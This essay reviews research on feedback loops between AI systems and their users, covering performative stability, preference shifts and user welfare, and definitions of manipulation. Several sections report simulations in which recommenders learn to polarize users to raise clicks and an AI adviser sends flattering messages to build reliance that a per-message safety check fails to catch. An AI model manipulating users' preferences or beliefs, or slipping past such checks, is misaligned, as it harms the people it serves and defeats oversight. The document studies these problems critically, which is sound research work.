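Qiu and colleagues tested whether the loop also works with beliefs expressed in words by simulating 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person began with a statement from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum on one of four topics, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read everyone's statements and issued a summary belief. The simulated people, who took the authority for an expert, then updated their own statements. Another language model scored each belief from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 were the two most extreme positions on the topic.

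Opinions on all four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9 rather than in the middle. On the Ginsburg question, initial beliefs formed two groups and averaged near 0.5 overall, but after 200 rounds almost everyone was around 0.9. The result held in eight runs.

The formal model doesn't explain this. Averaging beliefs that start around 0.5 should produce a consensus around 0.5, so something else must have pushed the group to one end. One possible cause is a leaning in GPT-4.1-Nano, which played every person as well as the authority. Qiu and colleagues did find that one effect they observed, a drift toward hedged statements, varied with the language model used. The simulation shows that a group of language-model agents can reach a uniform and extreme position through discussion, with no new evidence. It is much weaker evidence about people, who also hear from friends, read the news and sometimes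 ignore experts.

In these simulations, the authority was a language model that received the latest statements in its prompt and was not retrained. If the final state is a fixed point, it is a fixed point only of the opinions.

### What people type to chatbots

In the third part of the paper, Qiu and colleagues look for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation, such as "environmental protection", and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. For their main measure of diversity, they take random pairs of concepts and find the smallest branch that contains both. The measure is 1 if no pair shares a branch smaller than the whole tree and 0 if all the concepts are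 identical. The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

If chatting with a language model narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. A more specific prediction is that the trend should turn downward whenever the website switches to a new version, which OpenAI would have trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with available data. This test can support a causal claim because most other influences on users change gradually and shouldn't bend the trend suddenly on the date of a switch.

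Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity, time, language and other factors. Version switches were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07).

Even a real bend at each switch would not establish the whole loop. It would show that a new version changed what people wrote, but a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data. If the new one gave shorter answers to political questions, for instance, people might ask fewer follow-up questions. To isolate the loop, researchers would have to compare versions that differ only in whether the people who supplied the training data had already been using the earlier version. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occur.

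The measure also tracks topics rather than beliefs. Two people who take opposite sides on abortion mention the same concept, so the range of topics can narrow while disagreement grows. And a year of conversations can't show whether diversity has settled or is still falling.

Experiments with people provide better evidence for one half of the loop, the influence of AI systems on their users. Qiu and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot, who found that interacting with AI amplified people's biases, and other experiments in which opinions became less diverse. They object that this evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two classes, and that earlier studies mostly ignored the other half, in which the AI system learns from the people it has influenced. The influence can also correct errors. Qiu and colleagues also cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who reported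 that conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

### Shared and personal echo chambers

Qiu and colleagues expect language models to lock in beliefs across a whole population, whereas people usually worry that recommenders isolate individuals. A personalized recommender learns a separate profile for each user, so two people who start with slightly different opinions can receive increasingly different content. Developers mostly train a language model on the pooled preferences of all its users and then give everyone the same model. The model therefore passes on to the minority what it has learned from the majority.

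The contrast is one of degree, because recommenders also learn from pooled data and can make users more alike. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that studies of echo chambers in recommender systems have had conflicting results.

They argue that personalizing language models would only replace one collective echo chamber with many small ones, since lock-in can occur with any number of users. This is true in their formal model, but the condition for lock-in is harder to meet with a single user, where F is just λ₁λ₂. If the user and the language model trust each other equally, each has to trust the other more than itself before F exceeds 1. F can also exceed 1 if only one of them is very trusting. An assistant trained to agree with its user might have a λ₁ of 3, and then a user who discounted everything it said by half would still be locked in.

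## Why stability does not certify user welfare

A user whom an assistant has locked into a false belief is worse off by almost any standard. A user whose tastes have shifted is harder to judge, because they may like everything the platform now shows them. The platform's stability does not show that it serves such users well. It means only that the operator can keep refitting the model to their behavior without lowering the platform's loss, and nothing in the definition of stability connects that loss to users' welfare.

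### What stability compares

1. Performative stability compares models by the platform's own loss, on data from people whom the current model has already influenced.
2. Let w(θ) be how well off users are when the platform deploys θ. Since that comparison doesn't involve w, replacing w with its opposite, −w, would leave the same models stable. A stable model could therefore be the best one for users or the worst.
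3. Optimality has the same gap, because the performative risk doesn't contain w either.

To infer anything about welfare from a low loss, we need a premise that links the two, usually that people engage with what they value. This premise can fail at a single moment, if people click on things they would rather not see, and it can mislead over time, if the system has changed what they value. Either problem can occur without the other. In the two-genre example, users clicked only on what they liked, but the platform had changed what they liked. Conversely, someone whose tastes never change can still regularly watch videos they regret.

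Stability would not guarantee user welfare even if the loss measured welfare perfectly. Miller and colleagues showed that the only stable model can be the worst available model by the operator's own loss.

### Engagement at a single moment

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that someone will take it away. If the guest had finished the salad instead, they might have wanted a refill.

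Their model gives each user an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", and treats the preferences of system 2 as the user's actual ones. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v̄ to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest it wants to leave, but system 1 carries on to the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of items per visit is

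T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value of the visit to system 2 is

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants, and the second covers the part that only system 1 wants. System 2 foresees this, so the user stays away if S would be negative. The table uses v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net value |
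|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.867 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The last two rows have the same engagement, but the user gains nothing from visiting in one row and 3.75 in the other. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell them apart.

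Suppose the platform can vary only how moreish its content is. Making it more moreish lengthens each visit, but past some point visiting is no longer worthwhile, so the user quits and engagement drops to zero. Engagement therefore peaks at that point, where Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user's net value is exactly zero.

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If each item's value rises by 0.8p in the example, the net value of a visit climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.86, where visits are longest. Raising engagement therefore helps the user up to p = 0.5 and hurts them beyond it.

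The platform in this model wants to maximize user welfare and uses the length of visits as a proxy. It compares designs by the behavior each one actually produces, as an operator searching for a performatively optimal model would. The user can still end up with no net value. This result depends on defining welfare only by system 2's preferences. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment also counts would put the user's net value higher.

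In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

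Participants rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets that the ranking selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for political content. The ranking also favored tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

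Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences". That seems too strong for tweets in general, where the small difference in stated preferences favored the algorithm, but it fits political tweets.

An exploratory analysis reranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore show them less from their opponents. But half of the tweets in this small pool had been selected for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

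The audit covers one moment, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. It doesn't show whether the ranking had reached a fixed point. Years of using Twitter may also have influenced what participants said they wanted. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm affects whom people follow, and so over time it affects the chronological feed too.

### Which preferences should count

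If the system has changed what people want, we need to choose which preferences or interests to use when judging whether it serves them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to see more. If the system then stopped showing them, he would go back to not wanting them. The best policy is never to show them if we judge by his original preferences, and always to show them if we judge by the preferences he would acquire.

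In both cases, an operator who learns Bob's preferences, optimizes for them, and later learns them again gets the same policy as before. Both policies are therefore fixed points of retraining, and stability gives no reason to choose between them.

If a system is judged by Bob's starting preferences, those he had before exposure, it can't raise its score by changing them, but it can still do harm. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot serves those starting preferences, it will encourage the patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his starting ambition would push him into poetry and keep him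 there, changing his preferences by trying to satisfy the old ones.

The argument for using current preferences is that the person living through a moment should judge it. This also respects people who have changed their minds. But the system can then do well by making people easier to please. Showing Bob his first conspiracy theory scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores 100, so the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. Current preferences are also nearly useless for evaluating a stable system. If the loss accurately measures what users like at the moment, a stable model passes automatically, because no other model would please the same users more.

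Counterfactual preferences are those that people would have had without the system. Using them as the standard allows for ordinary change, so the system doesn't have to hold a teenager to their childhood tastes. However, nobody can observe these preferences, and people don't always develop well when left alone. A tutor who judged every lesson by what the pupil would have cared about without lessons would have little reason to encourage a new interest. It is also unclear what "without the system" means when a person's friends and the people who make what they watch also use it.

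Reflective preferences, which people would have if they were well informed and had thought things through, seem to avoid most of these problems. On reflection, a person could endorse an acquired interest in history and reject an acquired belief in a hoax. But someone has to decide what people would conclude after proper reflection, and platforms and users may disagree. Surveys like the one by Milli and colleagues come closer to measuring reflective preferences than clicks do, but the people answering them are the current users, with whatever preferences the system has given them.

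Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that avoids choosing one set of preferences to judge by. A policy passes if it does at least as well as no system at all, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The rule permits influence that the person would welcome under all of those preferences. When the sets conflict, as Bob's do, it may permit only leaving the person alone.

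### One simulation scored three ways

How far apart these yardsticks can be is clear from a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A user's preferences are a vector u, an item is a vector x, and the item's value to the user is u·x. In each step the user picks from a slate of items, with a probability proportional to

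(the item's share of the slate) × e^(βu·x)

Users' preferences shift toward ones they expect the platform to satisfy more easily. Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices less random around certain preferences, so a platform could gain engagement by moving users toward those preferences.

Some policies were trained to maximize engagement alone. Others, the penalized policies, were trained to give equal weight to engagement and to the value of the chosen items, judged by both the user's starting preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommender stands in for a world without the system. The myopic policies look only one step ahead, and the rest use reinforcement learning to maximize the total over time.

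| Total value of chosen items, judged by | Myopic, unpenalized | Reinforcement learning, unpenalized | Myopic, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the policy produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized reinforcement-learning policy ranks best of the four when judged by the preferences it produced, but worst on the other two measures. It drove users away from their starting preferences and gathered them in one region. The value of their choices was close to zero when judged by those starting preferences.

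With the penalty, the score by starting preferences rises to 6.21 and engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would consider small. Some of the improvement on the other two measures is also to be expected, because training rewarded the penalized policy for doing well on them.

Real platforms record clicks but cannot directly observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also developed a way to estimate preferences. They trained a neural network on records of which slates users saw and what they chose. The network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice formula above, which the method takes as known, converts that distribution into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the record. To forecast a new policy's effect,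 the network simulates a choice from the policy's next slate, adds it to the user's history, estimates the preferences again, and repeats the process. For users whom an earlier system has already influenced, a second network infers their starting preferences from their later choices.

The scores in the table rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same two reinforcement-learning policies with the estimated model, the penalized policy still scored higher overall. But the unpenalized policy's score by starting preferences rose from −0.08 to 1.28, and its score by the random-recommendation yardstick rose from −1.09 to 2.05. An operator relying on these estimates could have picked the better policy, but would have thought that the worse one did users some good.

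The method also depends on the formula assumed for how users choose, since different preferences can lead to the same clicks. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users, in a setting they had designed so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded.

The experiment also doesn't involve a performatively stable model. Reinforcement learning produced the extreme scores by planning ahead, not by repeated retraining to a fixed point. The result shows that a policy can look excellent by the preferences it created and worthless by those it replaced, but not how often retraining leads to such a policy. The myopic policy is closer to an ordinary recommender, and the gap between its scores, 5.71 and 1.99, is smaller.

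### When the settled state is better

Some induced shifts are good for people. A listener may come to love opera through recommendations, and someone may give up a false belief after talking with a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2024 that changing people may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. If such a system settles, the fixed point may keep its users in a state they have good reason to want. So stability isn't evidence of harm either, and neither is a change in users.

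*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a related disagreement about performativity in general. What the philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls the appraisal view is that the influence of predictions on people can be good, while the mitigation view is that modelers should counteract it. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory because the appraisal view may let values shape models in ways that make them less credible, and the mitigation view may give up real benefits.

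Economic models show that the same kind of equilibrium can be good or bad for everyone. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024) studies users who gain from getting likes and seeing views similar to their own, and lose from seeing views far from their own. Compared with no social media activity on a topic, the equilibrium leaves everyone better off if the topic is light, and everyone worse off if the topic is intense and society is polarized. Opinions are fixed in this model, so changed preferences do not explain the difference.

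Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, include the effect of retraining. In their model, people work in pairs and share the benefit of the product equally. Each person can do their part by hand at a cost c_h, have generative AI do it at a lower cost c_a, or do nothing. If both work by hand, the product is worth b to each of them. If both use AI, it is worth

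a = b − mx

where x is the share of the population using AI and m is the strength of model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train generative models on the output of earlier ones. People copy whichever strategy pays best.

If people wouldn't do a task without AI (b below 2c_h), AI raises welfare as long as using it is worthwhile at all. This holds even if collapse is strong, because nobody was doing the work before.

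For tasks that people would do even without AI (b above 2c_h), everyone ends up using AI if m is below 2(c_h − c_a), and welfare changes by c_h − c_a − m. If m is higher, some people use AI and others work by hand, and welfare changes by −x(c_h − c_a), which is always negative. Welfare therefore falls below that of a world without AI whenever m exceeds c_h − c_a, meaning that the loss in quality from everyone using AI is greater than the effort it saves each person. The table gives an example with b = 4.5, c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5, where welfare without AI is 2.5.

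| Strength of collapse (m) | Long-run outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | everyone uses AI | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | everyone uses AI | 2.2 |
| 2 | half use AI, half work by hand | 2.25 |

People keep using AI instead of going back to working by hand because each user keeps all of the saving in effort but bears only half of the loss in quality, while their partner bears the other half. When using AI and working by hand would leave a person equally well off, the total loss in quality is therefore twice the saving in effort.

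The title is broader than these results, since AI raises welfare in much of the model. Baumann and colleagues say a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harmful feedback. That follows in their model, where all workers and tasks of a given type are identical. In a real workplace, a mixture could also arise because AI is good at some parts of a job and people at others.

"Stable" here means that the population's mixture of strategies is dynamically stable. Baumann and colleagues don't model a developer who checks whether another model would have a lower loss. In their equations, the equilibrium at m = 0.4 is just as stable as the one at m = 0.8. Only comparing them with a world without AI shows that one leaves people better off and the other leaves them worse off.

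## Why stability does not show an absence of manipulation

At a stable point, the operator has nothing to gain from changing the model, but this is judged only on people whom the model has already influenced. Stability doesn't compare models on those people as they were before, or as they would be if the influence stopped. The comparison would come out the same whether the model had left everyone alone, persuaded them openly or worn them down over several years. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that, on data collected after deployment, there is "no incentive to deviate" from a stable model. This could be misread as showing that the system isn't manipulating anyone, since a manipulator would presumably still be trying to change people.

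### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering with an identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on the existing data, and reducing it counts as learning. The bracket is the further change in loss once people respond to the new model. If the bracket is negative, steering people has lowered the loss.

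Repeated retraining minimizes only the first term, but it can change users every time because the operator deploys the result. The table applies the identity to the coin example, in which fans of a genre would watch 60% of the time if the predictions did not influence them.

| Retraining | New θ | Change in loss from learning | Change in loss from steering | Fans who then watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
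| 1 | 0.100 | −0.0100 | −0.0060 | 63.0% |
| 2 | 0.130 | −0.0009 | −0.0023 | 63.9% |
| 3 | 0.139 | −0.0001 | −0.0008 | 64.2% |
| at the stable point | 0.143 | 0 | 0 | 64.3% |

Steering accounts for 46% of the total fall in the loss, although the operator never aimed to steer. In the example by Miller and colleagues, the same procedure moved viewers in a direction that raised the loss.

In the last row the steering term is zero, but fans still watch 4.3 points more than they would have. The term compares a new model with the one it replaces, so it is zero whenever an operator redeploys the same model, stable or not. Measuring how far the settled model has moved people requires a baseline from before the platform had any influence. In this example, the baseline is a model that predicts 50% for everyone, and the steering term against it is −0.0122.

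A recommender that optimizes only for the next click can even replace a taste completely. In the model from *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, repeatedly showing a user an item they like moves their taste all the way to it. The platform doesn't have to plan this repetition. Showing the user's best match raises their affinity for it at least as much as for any other item (before the model scales tastes back to length 1), so it remains the best match. A recommender that always chooses what the user currently likes most will therefore keep showing it. The user's taste converges even if each showing affects them less than the one before. If the strength of the effect, η, is 1/(t + 1) after t showings, an affinity of 0.1 rises to 0.71 after nine showings and above 0.99 after 99.

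### Policies that plan to change their users

A reinforcement-learning system can be stable even if it chooses its actions for their effect on people. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates, and Mandal and colleagues define that environment by its rewards and transition rules. If a user's taste is part of the state, the transition rules include how that taste changes with each recommendation. Policies are then compared under fixed rules for how people change, but the people themselves can still change. Suppose the best policy under those rules is to make new users angry in their first week and show them outrage for the following year. Retraining on the next group of users, who change in the same way, produces the same policy.

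*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows in a simulation that an algorithm can learn a policy like this. The paper models the recommender with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and separate nodes for decisions, states and rewards. The recommender's state contains recent clicks but not the interests behind them. Two students may both click on three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has the same record for both, but the student who follows politics is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

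Recommendations can also change those hidden interests, so the graph has a path from a recommendation through the user's later interests to later rewards. User tampering is "learnable" if changing interests along such a path would raise the expected reward. An algorithm "exploits" it if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later interests.

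The simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. Users who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

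With left-wing users, the learned policy spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. It could then return to left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. The policy tampered with every user except the centrist.

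A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Each right-wing post reduces the strong-left user's expected clicks by 0.3. If eight of them were enough to raise the click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the next seven left-wing posts would make up for the 2.4 lost clicks.

Every session starts with a user who has one of the five original profiles, so a policy that is optimal for one batch of users is optimal for the next. An operator who retrained the system would get the same policy and see much the same click rates each month. The reward function also works as intended, since it counts real clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that several proposals to stop systems from corrupting their own reward signal therefore don't apply to this problem.

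The result depends on the assumption that opposing posts polarize people. If such posts made people more moderate instead, as in the news model of Rossi and colleagues, this strategy would fail, though a planner might find another. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose simple Q-learning over the deep version, which platforms are more likely to use, because the simple version provably converges to the optimal policy. The simulation therefore shows that tampering can be optimal, but it is weaker evidence about whether a real platform's algorithm would learn to do it.

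### Incentives that appear when the training method changes

A platform can run into the same problem without meaning to use long-term planning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behavior even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. In the coin example, an incentive to exaggerate is still present at the stable point, since the loss would be lower at θ = 0.25 than at 0.143, but retraining doesn't respond to it.

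Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change in the training method could reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance in the next. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never accepted the higher error now to reduce it later.

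The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often did make the trade. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 gets an easier problem and a better score, so the procedure copies it.

In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that cares only about the current reward should always defect. Population-based training again led agents to cooperate. Even without such an outer loop, Q-learning that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly observes a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −1/2 for defecting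 after defecting, so cooperation looks better. A platform makes much the same comparison when it runs two models for months on separate groups of users and keeps the one with higher engagement.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who saw articles they cared about used the service more. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. An operator who first looked at the system then would have found accurate predictions and a user base that had stopped changing.

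The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. The increase appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent it by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

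Real platforms also have outer loops, in which companies repeatedly train, retrain and tune their models. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this process could favor the manipulative strategies that most increase a company's profits, even if each model optimizes only short-term metrics.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues group existing definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The table applies these four criteria to a myopic retrainer, which fits a model to predict the next click and redeploys it, and to a planning policy, which chooses recommendations for their effect on total engagement.

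| Account | Myopic retrainer | Planning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change users | none within one round of fitting; possibly present across rounds | present whenever changed users bring more reward later |
| Intent | no, if nothing in training takes the effect on users into account | yes, if it chooses actions because of that effect |
| Covertness | depends on what users know | depends on what users know |
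| Harm | depends on the welfare yardstick | depends on the welfare yardstick |

Passing the stability test settles none of these entries.

An incentive alone doesn't make a system manipulative, because the system may never act on it. A system with random settings could also, in principle, behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive to do so.

By intent, Carroll and colleagues mean that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, without any claim about consciousness. The policy in the political simulation fits this description well, because showing left-wing users posts they will ignore makes sense only if it brings a later benefit. However, the test for exploiting user tampering is too broad to identify intent. It would also count the retrainer in the coin example, which settles at 0.143 when predictions influence viewers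 and at 0.1 when they don't, only because it fits people who have changed. Recommendations that do worse now but lead to better results later would be better evidence of planning. Even then, Q-learning has no explicit model of its users that an auditor could inspect, and Carroll and colleagues say there is no agreed way to measure intent.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is covert. On one account, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But covertness can mean that people don't know a system is operating, how it makes decisions, or how engineers trained it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Most people know that video platforms are designed to hold their attention, so a feed could change their tastes without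 their noticing and arguably still fall outside this definition. Surveys are of limited help because users may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

Judging harm again requires deciding which preferences should count. Harm also distinguishes otherwise similar cases. For example, a program that picks math exercises has a strong incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

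### An adviser that builds reliance

Later research has looked for such influence in conversation. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Shen and colleagues found that agents with hidden incentives can produce measurable short-term changes in people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* takes up the longer term with a mathematical model of a person who consults an AI adviser that can only send messages. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. (Here ε measures reliance, not the sensitivity of a distribution map.) Each message changes this reliance:

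new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the message builds it. The paper's example is someone who stops checking an assistant's driving directions and, a year later, couldn't find the way alone.

The adviser can either answer plainly, with η = 0, or send a cultivating message, which is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating costs c in approval now. Each unit of reliance then adds α to the approval of every later message, because people who defer to the adviser question it less. If the adviser discounts each later round by a factor γ, one cultivating message pays for itself when

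γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) > c

The left side shrinks as reliance grows, so when reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to cultivate at first and then stop. With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, an adviser with γ below about 0.91 never cultivates. At γ = 0.95 it cultivates for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice 47% of the time. If reliance returns to zero after every session, the same adviser never cultivates in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

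The paper next considers a safety check that limits how far each message can shift the probabilities of the person's actions. The limit is the person's current reliance, ε. Because the person ignores the message with probability 1 − ε, no message can exceed that limit, so every message passes whether reliance is 1% or 90%.

This is less surprising given that the limit rises with reliance. If the limit had stayed at a level certified at launch, say 5%, a message telling a person with 47% reliance to do something they would never have done alone would have exceeded it. However, the paper also points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was already going to do, and no limit on the effect of single messages, however strict, would catch that. A fixed limit could therefore detect when a system uses its influence, but not when that influence grows. The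 stability test's baseline also moves, because it evaluates each model on users as they are by then.

If the adviser cultivates in every round, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), where growth and fading balance. The paper's supplement calls this point performatively stable, but that is true only under further conditions. The formula gives the level that constant cultivation leads to, whether or not that is the adviser's best policy. Under Perdomo and colleagues' original definition, the point isn't stable. If reliance is held at that level, a plain answer gets c more approval than a cultivating message, so an operator who retrained on current approval would switch to plain answers, and reliance would fade.

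The balance point can be stable in the reinforcement-learning sense if the adviser is patient enough to go on cultivating forever. In the paper's computed example, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser cultivates whenever reliance is below a stopping level of about 0.74. Reliance settles at the balance point, 0.67, so the adviser never stops. This policy is a fixed point of retraining, and under it the adviser keeps sacrificing approval to hold a person's reliance in place. When the stopping level is below the balance point, reliance instead hovers around the stopping level.

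The model shows that such a policy is possible but doesn't show how common it is. It isn't fitted to data about people. It assumes that reliant users give higher approval and that reliance grows whether or not the advice is good. It leaves out changes in what people want.

### Influence that nobody planned

One might object that a myopic retrainer doesn't manipulate its users, because any change in them is a side effect of fitting a model to their clicks. Susser and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Without the requirement of intent, the definition could also cover accidents. A system that tries actions at random might once do something covert and harmful that raised its reward, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation.

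Carroll and colleagues report the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator doesn't have to be aware of any intent to manipulate. It is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. A company that kept maximizing watch time after learning what this did to its viewers might meet that standard. The manipulator would then be the company, not the model. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. Laws differ on whether intent is needed. For example, manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

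*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern that serves to bring about some outcome. A settled loop has much the same effect on every new user, but that regularity alone doesn't make its influence systematic in this sense, because a side effect can be regular too. Suppose, though, that a company tried several models and kept the one with the highest engagement, and that model had the highest engagement because it changed people's tastes. Its effect on users would then be the reason it was still in use, even if nobody at the company knew.

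The objection is sound for the coin example, where the pull on viewers lowers the loss but plays no part in how the operator chooses the model. It is much weaker for a model that a company kept because of its effect on users. A stability test can't distinguish these cases. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, once a user's taste has reached an item, myopic and planning recommenders would both keep showing that item, because nothing else could score higher now or later. Both would then produce the same data and pass the test, even if only the planner had chosen the item to change the user.

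## How to tell whether a settled system has moved its users

An operator can retrain a model on current data to check whether it is stable. To check whether the system has moved its users, someone has to compare them with people who never used it or who used a different version.

Current data can't replace that comparison. In the two-genre example, the all-A platform gets a click rate of 70% from a user whose taste for A it raised from 0.4 to 0.7, and it would get the same rate from someone who arrived with a taste of 0.7. Retraining returns the same model for both, and more data from the same feed would not distinguish the two users. A record of what users liked on arrival would help, but people also change for reasons unrelated to the platform.

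### What a platform's logs can reveal

A deterministic recommender always shows the same items to users with the same history. If it never shows genre B to users with a certain history, its logs contain no reactions to B from those users. Users who did see B have different histories, and whatever made their histories different may also explain their reactions, so an analyst can't assume the first group would react the same way.

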